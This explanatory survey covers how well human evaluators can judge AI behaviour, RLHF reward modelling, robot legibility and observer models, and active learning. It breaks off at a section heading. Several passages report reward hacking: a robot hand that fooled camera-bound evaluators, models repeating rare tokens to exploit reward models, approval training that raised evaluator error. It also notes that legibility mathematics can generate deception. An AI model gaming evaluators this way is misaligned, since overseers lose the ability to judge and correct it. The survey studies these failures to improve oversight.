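# Keeping AI behaviour within the range that human evaluators can judge

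## What is the range of behaviour that a person can judge well?

Developers of AI systems rely on human evaluators, who look at what a system did and say whether it was good. Some of these verdicts become training data, and others serve as checks before or after release. Both uses assume that the verdicts are mostly right, and for much ordinary behaviour they are. Anyone can see whether a robot arm put the cup on the shelf, or whether a chatbot replied in the language of the question. People are worse at judging behaviour they have never seen, behaviour that could not happen in the physical world, and behaviour that takes special knowledge to check.

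An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, now usually a trained neural network. A trajectory is one run of the agent's behaviour. For a robot, this is the sequence of situations and movements; for a language model, it may be a whole text or a long series of steps with a browser or a code editor. Evaluators see only trajectories, or pieces of them, so they have to infer any judgement about a policy from a sample of its behaviour.

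### How human judgments train a policy

The standard way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, in work on video games and simulated robots. RLHF has three steps.

Christiano's team showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

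The developers then fit a reward model, a network that predicts those judgments. It scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their totals, R(A) and R(B): 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

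In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes the policy by trying out behaviour, scoring it with the reward model, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward model provides the scores instead of people because a policy needs far more feedback than people could give. Christiano's contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

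*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same steps to text, starting from a model that already imitated written summaries of Reddit posts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, still describes this sequence.

To allow for human mistakes, Christiano's team assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, however clear the difference between the clips. Since a random answer is wrong half the time, this sets a minimum error rate of about 5%. The minimum is the same for every kind of behaviour, which simplifies the statistics but probably doesn't match how people make mistakes. If people's errors cluster on certain kinds of behaviour, the reliability of their comparisons depends heavily on which kinds the policy produces.

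### The competence region

Suppose that a trajectory τ has a reference verdict, the one that a well-informed judge would reach with all the relevant facts, and let e(τ) be the chance that an evaluator H reaches a different verdict. H's competence region is the set of all trajectories with e(τ) ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerable error rate, say 5%. A policy stays inside the region if at most a share δ of its behaviour falls outside. Where evaluators compare two trajectories, as they do in RLHF, τ stands for the pair.

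The two tolerances together limit H's overall error rate. H errs at a rate of at most ε inside the region and could be wrong every time outside it, so the overall rate is at most (1 − δ)ε + δ. If ε is 5% and δ is 10%, the limit is 14.5%. Perfect judgment inside the region would lower it only to 10%.

All of this assumes that a judgement can be correct or incorrect. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda on human supervision, likewise assumes that an output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. This assumption suits program code, proofs and restaurant orders, but is a poor fit for matters of taste. If two people prefer different summaries because they want different things from them, neither has made an error, and e(τ) is undefined until someone decides whose purposes count.

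The range also depends on the person and the situation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that an expert can easily supervise some tasks that a non-expert cannot. Even experience in the right field may not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code from ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, but some clearly lacked knowledge that the task needed, such as knowledge of a particular software library.

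Time matters too, but having plenty of it doesn't ensure good judgement. Those reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up, but they still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI critics did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites evaluators who missed over half of the critical errors in summaries even with no time limit.

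Tools can widen the range of behaviour that a person can judge well, without any change in the person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labellers a language model that wrote criticisms of summaries. The labellers found about 50% more flaws with its help. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead, so the researchers knew what flaws those summaries were meant to contain. The labellers found these intended flaws 50% more often when they had the model's criticisms.

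How well people can judge behaviour also depends on what they can see. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which evaluators watched flat renderings of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle the evaluators could not tell this from reaching for it. The task was trivial to judge and the evaluators were presumably competent, but they had no second camera angle.

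### The same evaluators, different behaviour

A numerical example shows why it matters whether behaviour falls inside the evaluators' competence region. Suppose evaluators look at 1,000 candidate behaviours, and half of those inside the region and half of those outside it are bad. They approve all the good behaviours, along with 5% of the bad ones inside the region and 50% of the bad ones outside it.

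| | 100 candidates outside | 900 candidates outside |
|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates inside the region | 450 | 50 |
| Approved, at 5% | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad candidates outside the region | 50 | 450 |
| Approved, at 50% | 25 | 225 |
| All bad candidates approved | 47.5 | 227.5 |
| Good candidates approved | 500 | 500 |
| Bad share of all approvals | 8.7% | 31% |

The evaluators are the same in both columns, but the behaviour they judge has changed. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad behaviours that evaluators approve, rises from 9.5% to 45.5%. A company that tested its evaluators only on familiar examples would miss this increase, because it would measure 5% in both cases.

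The example assumes that the move happens. Whether training causes such a move has to be tested, and in some experiments with language models, training for approval has raised the false-positive rate.

### Unfamiliar, unrealistic, or too hard to check

Discussions of "strange" AI behaviour often run together three different ways of leaving the region.

Behaviour is unfamiliar when the evaluator has not seen anything like it before, but it can still be realistic and even simple. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would probably not do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it, although one who does can fix it in seconds. Such behaviour becomes more familiar as the evaluator gains experience.

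Behaviour is unrealistic when it breaks the regularities of the world that the evaluator's intuitions come from. For example, a simulated walker might cross a room by vibrating because the simulator gets friction slightly wrong. Years of watching animals and people walk give a viewer little help in deciding whether the walker is doing well, or what it is trying to do. Unrealistic behaviour is not always unfamiliar, since someone who debugs simulators for a living may have seen the same glitch many times. It is also sometimes very easy to judge, as with a page of repeated nonsense syllables, which is plainly bad.

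The remaining case is work that looks ordinary, such as a proof, a legal memo or a block of code, but contains a mistake that the evaluator has no practical way to find. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on the use of AI in university mathematics, separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. Putting a proposed solution back into its equation is a bounded check, because it is short and takes less work than finding the solution. There is no such shortcut for deciding whether a research-level argument holds, and the checker needs much the same competence as the author. People who lack that competence judge by appearances. *Ascertaining Learning* cites earlier work in which undergraduates could do poorly at judging whether a purported proof was valid, and might go by its format, symbols and air of authority. The evaluators of language-model answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise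 took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Keeping an agent close to behaviour that people have seen before should reduce unfamiliar and unrealistic behaviour. It does little about a fluent but wrong proof, which evaluators accept because it already resembles what they have seen before.

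### Where the reward model has data

RLHF is also limited by the range of outputs that the reward model can score accurately, however competent the human evaluators are. The reward model learns from judgments on particular samples, typically outputs of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses how the reward model becomes inaccurate as training changes the policy and its outputs stop resembling those samples. Casper and colleagues observe that the region where the reward model is inaccurate "is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality that people see in the outputs stalls or falls. Even unlimited labels on the old samples would not fix this, because a reward model generally cannot reproduce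 human judgment exactly. It learns the best approximation for the data it has, and the best approximation for the old outputs is usually not the best one for the new outputs.

Behaviour can be outside the reward model's region but inside the person's, or the reverse. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes language models that repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores. Any reader could reject such text, so it is outside the reward model's region but well inside the person's. In the other direction, McAleese and colleagues ran their AI critic over ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", and it identified hundreds of errors. A reward model trained on such data would have had plenty of examples, but some of them would have been wrongly labelled.

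Fixing one problem may therefore leave the other unsolved. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original policy was. This needs no new human labels, and it improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. The KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it drifts from its starting point, helps keep its outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data. Neither method corrects labels that were wrong to begin with. Developers can also collect fresh judgments on the new outputs, which extends the range of outputs that the reward model can score accurately, provided that the evaluators can judge them.

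### Measuring evaluators' errors

To estimate e(τ), researchers need cases where they know the right verdict and the evaluator does not. Some tasks come with answers. For others, an expert can provide the right verdict and a non-expert can act as the evaluator. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems whose results are already known. Researchers can instead plant errors in sound work.

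Planting errors lets researchers know exactly what there was to find, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted with bugs that earlier raters had caught in the model's own code. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and on average more severe, but they were not mistakes the model had made itself. The natural bugs were easier to spot because the sample contained only bugs that somebody had already caught. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into similar limits when testing AI reviewers on a hundred errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have caught all hundred.

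A single error rate can hide this kind of imbalance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human reference labels on a benchmark for AI agents. An AI judge assessing whether the agent had completed its task correctly failed only 1.8% of the successes but passed 39.9% of the failures, which is the more dangerous error for training.

Agreement between raters measures how consistently different people label the same item, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains, so it is a poor substitute for known answers, even though those are expensive to obtain. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from several RLHF projects, both among raters and between raters and researchers. Two raters can agree perfectly because a long list of references misled them both, and low agreement may reflect legitimate differences of view. Even agreement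 with a trusted reference can mislead when one answer is common. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found that always answering "compliant" scored 0.688 for agreement with human labels on whether agents had followed their rules, while the four real evaluators scored between 0.595 and 0.672.

Evaluators' confidence is no safer a guide to how well they can judge. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display people use to review a web-browsing agent's work so that it spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 of a standard deviation. These estimates are rough because the sample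 was small, but a developer who relied on participants' confidence would have considered the new display a clear success.

Experts' doubt carries some information about whether a rating is wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve experts how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after replacing some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts' agreement separated 26 planted errors from 80 sound ratings with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen error would draw less agreement than a randomly chosen sound rating about 77% of the time. The researchers had first excluded any planted error that a viewer could not verify from the video, or on which the experts had no clear consensus, which is close to restricting the test to the experts' competence region. AISI lists as an open question whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve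 training, and the hard cases for that proposal are the ones that Dong and colleagues had to exclude.

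## How do people work out what an agent is doing, and when does this fail?

To judge an agent's behaviour, an evaluator usually needs some idea of what the agent is trying to do. The people who watched a robot hand hover in front of an object misjudged this, because from their viewpoint the hand seemed to be reaching for it. Roboticists have studied this kind of inference for more than a decade, since anyone who shares a workspace with a robot has to guess where it is heading in time to help or keep out of its way. They have built observer models, which are mathematical accounts of what a watcher infers from an agent's behaviour, and have some evidence about where these models fail to match what real watchers infer.

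### Reasoning back from action to goal

People tend to see movement as aimed at a goal, and they expect whoever is moving to pursue that goal efficiently. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. It lets an observer infer the goal from the movement. If someone in a kitchen walks straight towards the fridge, the fridge is a good guess. If they walk past it, the fridge becomes a poor guess, because that would be a wasteful way to get there. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum called this inverse planning in 2009, since it reverses the process of planning actions to achieve a goal.

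Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, turned the idea into formulas for robots. Suppose that a robot started at S, has now reached Q, and is heading for one of a known list of goals. The observer gives each goal G the probability

P(G | path so far to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here C is the cost of a path, for example its length. V_G(Q) is the least cost of getting from Q to G, V_G(S) is the least cost of getting from the start S to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means the observer then rescales the results to add up to one over the listed goals.

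The formula compares the most efficient trip to G that begins with the path the observer has just seen to the most efficient trip to G overall. If the two are equally efficient, the robot has wasted no effort on its way to G, and the fraction equals 1. Each unit of wasted effort divides the fraction by about 2.7.

Two properties of motion come out of this. Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. The score for it is an average, over the whole motion, of the probability that the observer gives to the real goal G*:

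Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early in the motion, so the robot gets more credit for revealing its goal sooner. A common choice is T − t for a motion that lasts T seconds. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Its score is exp(−C(whole path)), so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest C.

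### Why a legible path is often not the expected one

Suppose a robot is at (0, 0) and has two equally likely goals, A at (−3, 4) and B at (3, 4), with path length as the cost. Both goals are 5 units away, and the robot is going to B.

If the robot moves one unit along the straight line to B, it reaches (0.6, 0.8), which is 4 units from B and about 4.82 from A. This move adds no extra distance to its route if its goal is B, and about 0.82 units if its goal is A. The scores are 1 for B and exp(−0.82) ≈ 0.44 for A, so P(B) is about 1/1.44, or 0.69.

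Now suppose the agent moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0). This is wasteful for either goal, by 0.47 units for B and 1.66 for A, but the greater waste for A raises P(B) to about 0.77.

| | Straight to B | One unit sideways, then straight to B |
|---|---|---|
| P(B) after one unit | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Legibility score at constant speed, with f(t) = T − t | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Length of the whole path | 5 | 5.47 |
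| Predictability, relative to the straight path | 1 | 0.62 |

The sideways path is 9% longer and would look odd to an observer who knew that the robot wanted B, but it would be more helpful to one who didn't know. The conflict arises because the most efficient start towards B is also a fairly efficient start towards A. The robot can only rule out A by doing something that makes little sense for A, which usually means taking a less efficient path to B as well. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

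The most legible path is sometimes also the most direct. When three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is a straight line, because a detour to either side would suggest one of its neighbours. The closer together the goals are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its movement to show which one it is heading for.

The exact probabilities also depend on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If every cost in the example counted double, P(B) after one straight unit would be 0.84 instead of 0.69. Many later models represent this expectation with a multiplier on cost. The observer expects the agent to behave at random when the multiplier is zero, and never to waste a step when it is very high.

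### How much exaggeration people can follow

A small detour raises the legibility score, so a planner that maximizes the score will produce larger ones. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents an algorithm that starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The paper proves that in a simple scene with two goals and a cost function based on squared speed, the adjustments never end. The path keeps bending further from the other goal, and the score keeps rising however absurd the path becomes.

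Dragan and Srinivasa expected real observers to stop comparing how wasteful such motion was for each goal. People might instead decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal. So they let the algorithm maximize legibility only among paths whose cost, C(path), was at most β. They called this set of paths a trust region because they trusted the observer model within it. The theory doesn't supply a value for β, which has to come from tests on people.

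For the main experiment, the researchers made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path, and the others showed the most legible path for β = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and showed each of them one video, slowed down to 28 seconds. Participants stopped the video as soon as they felt confident about the goal and then named it. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The researchers removed incomplete data and people who failed an attention check, which left 297 results.

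The value of β significantly affected legibility (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001). Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at β = 40. But scores did not fall significantly beyond 40, even at 320, so the second half of the prediction failed.

The individual scores suggested why. With the most exaggerated paths, almost everyone either stopped the video to guess at the very beginning or waited until the end, so the measure could not detect confusion midway through the motion.

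Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people and three of the paths: the predictable one, β = 40 and β = 320. This time everyone saw the first half of the motion, named a goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy and confidence were highest at β = 40. The path's effect on confidence, with confident wrong answers counted as negative, was significant but not large (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = 0.03). The paper reports the follow-up comparison for β = 40 as t(57) = 2.43, p = 0.45, but the p-value is probably a misprint, since that t corresponds to about 0.02.

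The clearest result came from asking people how strongly they believed the robot was going to neither goal. They believed this much more at β = 320 than at β = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001), although the scene contained no third goal.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from one scene with a dot on a flat surface, and the value of 40 applies only to that scene. It still shows that a score from an observer model can keep rising after real observers have started to lose track. The trust region is a rough competence region only for the question of where the robot is going, and the researchers could find its edge only by asking people. They acknowledge that the limit keeps the planner away from motion that the model gets wrong but doesn't correct the model.

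### Goals that are not on the list

The formula fails for bizarre motion because its probabilities always add up to one over the listed goals, with no option for "none of these". If a path is a terrible way to reach A and a slightly less terrible way to reach B, the formula gives B a high probability.

The path so far makes no difference either. It multiplies every goal's score by the same factor, which cancels out when the observer rescales the scores. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardiña proved that goal probabilities of this kind do not depend on the agent's past behaviour, and rewrote the calculation to use only the starting point and the current location. An observer using this method would assign the same probabilities to a robot that went round the room ten times before arriving at Q as to one that went there directly.

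The example with goals A and B shows how much this matters when the robot goes further and further sideways before turning towards B. We can compare the original formula with one that adds the hypothesis "none of these", which has a fixed score of 0.05 on the scale where a perfectly efficient path scores 1. The value 0.05 is only illustrative.

| Distance sideways | Extra length of the whole path | P(B), two goals only | P(B), with "none of these" added | P("none of these") |
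|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 261% | 0.996 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

After moving 10 units sideways, the robot is further from B than when it started, yet the original formula gives B a probability of 99.6%. With the extra hypothesis, a modest detour still makes the observer more sure of B, but beyond a certain point each further step makes the observer less sure. Dragan and Srinivasa expected this pattern, and it appears without a separate limit on how inefficient the path can be.

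Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, proposed an extra hypothesis of this kind. Under this hypothesis, the agent might do anything, so every possible behaviour has the same small probability. The observer starts out thinking the hypothesis is less likely than the ordinary explanations. They point out that earlier work on legibility had in effect given the hypothesis a starting probability of zero.

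Researchers tested the idea with pictures of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. The robot could not move backwards, so once it had gone far enough to one side, it could no longer reach the mail. By the older definition, this path is excellent evidence that the robot was fetching coffee. But of the 30 people whose answers the researchers kept, 27 said it was fetching neither. For a more ordinary path, 28 of 31 people correctly answered coffee.

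However, the set-up encouraged this answer. The instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included an unexplained plant and bin. The experiment therefore shows that people readily think of other explanations when they have reason to believe some exist. In Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up, the scene showed only two goals and belief in "neither" still rose, although the researchers prompted this answer by asking about it.

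Other researchers have kept the list of possible goals fixed and lowered the observer's confidence instead. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that leading methods gave counterintuitive results for agents that were even slightly inefficient. Their formula measures how inefficient the agent seems and lowers the observer's confidence to match.

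*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) gets a similar effect by measuring efficiency as a ratio: the cost of the best plan for a goal divided by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions observed so far. In the example with A and B, one unit sideways gives ratios of 0.91 for B and 0.75 for A. After ten units, the ratios are 0.28 and 0.21. The gap shrinks as the behaviour gets worse, so the observer model's probabilities move back towards an even split. That is better than false confidence, but an even split between coffee and mail is still different from concluding that the robot wants neither.

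People may also not rely on efficiency as much as all these models assume. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* builds on experiments by Berkovitz (2018), in which people often recognized the goal of a far-from-optimal movement quickly and correctly, and took longer over optimal ones. Legibility explains part of this, since the best path can fit several goals and a detour can show which one is meant. But if people also use cues that have little to do with efficiency, a limit on how inefficient a movement can be will exclude some movements that they would understand.

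### When the observer is wrong about the agent

So far the observer has been unsure only about the agent's goal. People can also be wrong about what an agent is able to do, or about the drawbacks of its actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), gives the example of a robot whose arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The robot takes a roundabout route to protect its arm, which seems pointless to someone who hasn't thought about the arm.

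The book calls an agent's behaviour explicable when it is close to what a person expects, given their mental model of the agent. The researchers score a plan by measuring its distance from the nearest plan the person would expect. This distance may be a difference in cost or in the actions used.

Explicability is close to predictability as Dragan and colleagues defined it, but they assumed that the robot and the observer use the same cost function. Explicability does not require this assumption, so a plan that is optimal for the robot can still be inexplicable to the observer.

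Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, connect explicability with the "none of these" hypothesis. They define behaviour as explicable to the extent that the observer still believes one of the explanations on the list. For behaviour to be legible, the observer must also believe the right one, so an inexplicable plan can't be legible. If the observer has only one explanation in mind and judges whole plans by their cost, this definition of explicability reduces to the older one based on distance.

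The probabilistic version also predicts something that distance alone does not, which is that a detour should be more surprising when the agent ignored many better options. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing people two maps with the same detour, one of which allowed more routes to the goal. The 22 people whose answers they kept rated their surprise at 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This fits the prediction, but the difference is small, and the researchers had discarded about a third of the answers.

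When people cannot make sense of a robot's plan, the robot can either switch to a plan they expect or explain why its own is better. Switching can strengthen false beliefs about the robot, because a person who sees it behave as those beliefs predict becomes surer of them. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They also note that an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether it is leading them to a true or a false conclusion, and that the same mathematics can generate deliberate deception. An evaluator's feeling of understanding an agent is therefore weak evidence that they do understand it. The evaluators who watched the robot hand, for example, thought its behaviour made sense, but they had misread it.

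### Plans that make the next step obvious

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its actions, because there may be several good ways to reach it. Suppose a robot on a grid has to get to a cell two steps to the right and one step up. There are three equally short routes. If it goes up first, only one of them remains, so an observer can tell what it will do next. If it goes right first, two remain. Length gives the robot no reason to prefer any of the three routes, but going up first makes the rest of its path much easier to predict.

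Fisac, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), wrote planners that take account of this. In a t-predictable plan, the first t actions make the remaining ones as easy as possible to anticipate. In a first experiment, the planner with t = 1 performed well across different conditions, so they compared it with an ordinary optimal planner in a game with real robots. One robot drove to five power sources and switched them off one after another, while a participant steered a second robot by phone and had to predict and adapt to the first robot's actions. The participants knew the purpose of the mission from the start, so they needed the first robot's opening move to give them a clue to the rest of its plan.

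A plan can be predictable in this sense without being explicable. After a robot makes a strange detour, there may be only one sensible way to continue, so an observer can predict its next ten steps without knowing why it took the detour. An evaluator may therefore be able to predict an agent's actions but not judge whether it should take them.

### Planning with an observer in mind

Each of these properties began with its own definition and algorithm. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) brought them into one framework, called observer-aware planning, which *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extended. Ordinary planning rewards an agent for the situations it brings about, and observer-aware planning also makes its rewards depend on what an observer believes.

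The agent first needs to simulate those beliefs. For each goal the observer might attribute to it, the agent works out the best behaviour. It then assumes that the observer expects mostly this behaviour with some mistakes, and that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. After every action, it updates the simulated beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence.

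The choice of reward determines which property the agent aims for. An agent meant to be legible loses more reward the further the observer is from being certain of its real goal. An agent meant to be explicable loses more reward the more probability the observer gives to random behaviour, which stands for "none of these goals". An agent meant to be predictable loses more reward the more likely a sensible observer is to guess its next action wrong. The agent can also earn rewards for its task, so the designer decides how much efficiency to give up for clarity.

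Lepers and colleagues added observers who see only part of what happens. Their agent may choose one route over another because the observer can see the agent there. Such a planner could in principle have handled the case of the robot hand by taking the camera angle into account. But it would have needed a reason to make its behaviour clear, and training rewarded the hand only for looking successful.

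All of this depends on the simulated observer being accurate. Persiani and Hellström describe two layers of reasoning about minds, in which the robot's model of what the person thinks includes the person's model of the robot. If either layer is wrong, a plan that looks clear in the calculation can be confusing in practice. In their tests on standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left little room to increase legibility. To limit exaggeration, they had to add a term that balanced legibility against efficiency.

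### Observer models learned from data

Nearly every model so far relies on a researcher's guess about what people expect. For a dot moving on a flat surface, the shortest path is a reasonable guess. Dragan and Srinivasa also applied their method to an arm with seven joints, but they warned that nobody knew what motion people expect from such an arm. Their earlier studies suggested that observers differ about what counts as efficient. The expected "path" of a language model is even harder to write down.

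Researchers can instead learn the observer model from data. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains a neural network that takes a position and a possible goal and estimates how strongly passing through that position suggests that goal. Adding up these estimates along a path gives each goal a score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. In principle the training data are easy to collect, since researchers can show people many movements and ask them where the robot is going. They then adjust the network until its probabilities match how often people chose each goal.

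In the experiments, however, the training labels came from four existing formulas, including Dragan's, and not from people. The network learned to imitate all four, handled new arrangements and numbers of objects, and needed less data than a rival method. It is therefore flexible enough to represent the usual theories, but the experiments didn't test whether it would learn what people really infer. Its probabilities also add up to one over the listed goals, so even with human labels it would need a "none of these" answer to register confusion.

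Some earlier systems learned directly from people. Wallkötter and colleagues describe one by Busch and others (2017), in which observers guessed the robot's goal and their responses were used to reward it. Because such a robot learns how to move in the scenes where it trained, it may need retraining, often with new human data, when the scene changes.

Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, networks that generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can be adjusted from deliberately ambiguous, through predictable, to highly legible movement. On a simulated reaching task, it matched the best previous method at the legible end and always reached its target.

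*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, by Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that checks, before moving, whether another possible goal lies inside an ellipse around the route to its own. If one does, the robot moves legibly, exaggerating its motion to make its goal clear. Otherwise it takes the efficient path.

Neither evaluation involved human observers. Both used a measure that adds up the robot's distance from the wrong goal, with more weight on the early part of the motion. A robot that rushed off in the opposite direction would score very well, so the measure has the same flaw as the original legibility score. In practice, the training data restrain these robots by acting as an unstated trust region, because the robots imitate example movements that were smooth curves ending at the goal.

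Lepers and colleagues and Persiani and Hellström did not test their new planners on people either; both groups used benchmark problems. The evidence from people is mostly older. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a thesis that grew out of the original research, reported that predictable and legible motion improved people's performance in a physical task with a robot and increased their trust and comfort. This is good reason to think that moderate legibility is useful, but it provides little evidence about how accurate current scores are at the extremes, where optimization is most likely to exploit them.

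Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a way to base these models on human data again. They argue that people's expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost function, and that an observer may not reason like the robot's planner. They suggest asking people to demonstrate the movement they would choose or approve of, and treating the spread of these movements as an estimate of what those people expect. The robot can then refine the estimate while it works, by lowering the probability of movements that make people step in and raising the probability of those they let continue.

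This is a proposal, and according to the paper, the estimates would need to be checked against people's reports of surprise and how well they predict what the robot will do. Interventions are also an imperfect signal, because someone who can't tell what a robot is doing may not know when to step in. Researchers have since approached this problem by studying how people correct a robot arm. People demonstrate sensible movements, so a model that learns from demonstrations has almost no data about strange ones, and its estimates for those depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

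## What happens when people are asked to judge unrealistic behaviour?

Demonstrations contain very little strange behaviour, so a developer who wants people to judge it has to generate some and ask them. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried something similar in 1992, long before RLHF, when they trained a neural network to recognize handwritten characters. Their algorithm composed its own images instead of choosing them from a collection, and a person had to label them. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that many of the images contained no recognizable symbol, only meaningless hybrid characters. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, add that labels for such images are likely to contain more mistakes.

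The method had worked when a computer supplied the labels. In earlier work, Baum and Lang used it to reconstruct the behaviour of randomly generated neural networks, which could label any input correctly, however odd. Standard training on the larger networks got stuck after 150 hours of computing time, fitting only 90% of its training data.

Settles also describes a laboratory robot that ran yeast experiments under the control of a learning algorithm. Each experiment put a mutant strain in a particular growth medium, and the label was whether the strain grew. With this approach, materials cost a third as much as if the robot had always run the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as if it had chosen experiments at random. Unnatural combinations of strain and medium caused no trouble, because the yeast still either grew or didn't.

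### Why the most informative questions are hard for people

Suppose a person has labelled one image 0 and another 8. An algorithm can generate any image on a scale between them, and somewhere on this scale the correct label changes. The algorithm first asks the person to label the midpoint. If they answer "0", the change must be in the half nearer the 8, and otherwise in the half nearer the 0. Each correct answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. With randomly chosen images, the same precision would take a thousand labels or more.

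After the first few questions, every image is close to the point where a 0 becomes an 8, which is where people find it hardest to tell the two apart. A more efficient search gets there sooner.

Information theory can measure how much human error reduces the value of an answer. A reliable answer provides one bit of information if the algorithm considers the question 50:50, but only 0.29 bits on average if the algorithm was already 95% sure. An algorithm that ignores human error will therefore always choose the 50:50 question. However, if people get that question wrong 30% of the time, their answer provides just 0.12 bits, and if they guess, it provides none.

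This strategy works well when the labels are reliable. In an artificial example from Settles, with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a classifier was 70% accurate when trained on 30 random points and 90% accurate when trained on 30 points chosen for their uncertainty. The correct labels were known in advance, so borderline points were as easy to label as any others.

People may also do well early in training, when the algorithm is often uncertain about cases that are obvious to them. As the boundary it has learned gets closer to theirs, its uncertain cases are increasingly ones that people are unsure about too.

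### How people respond to blended images

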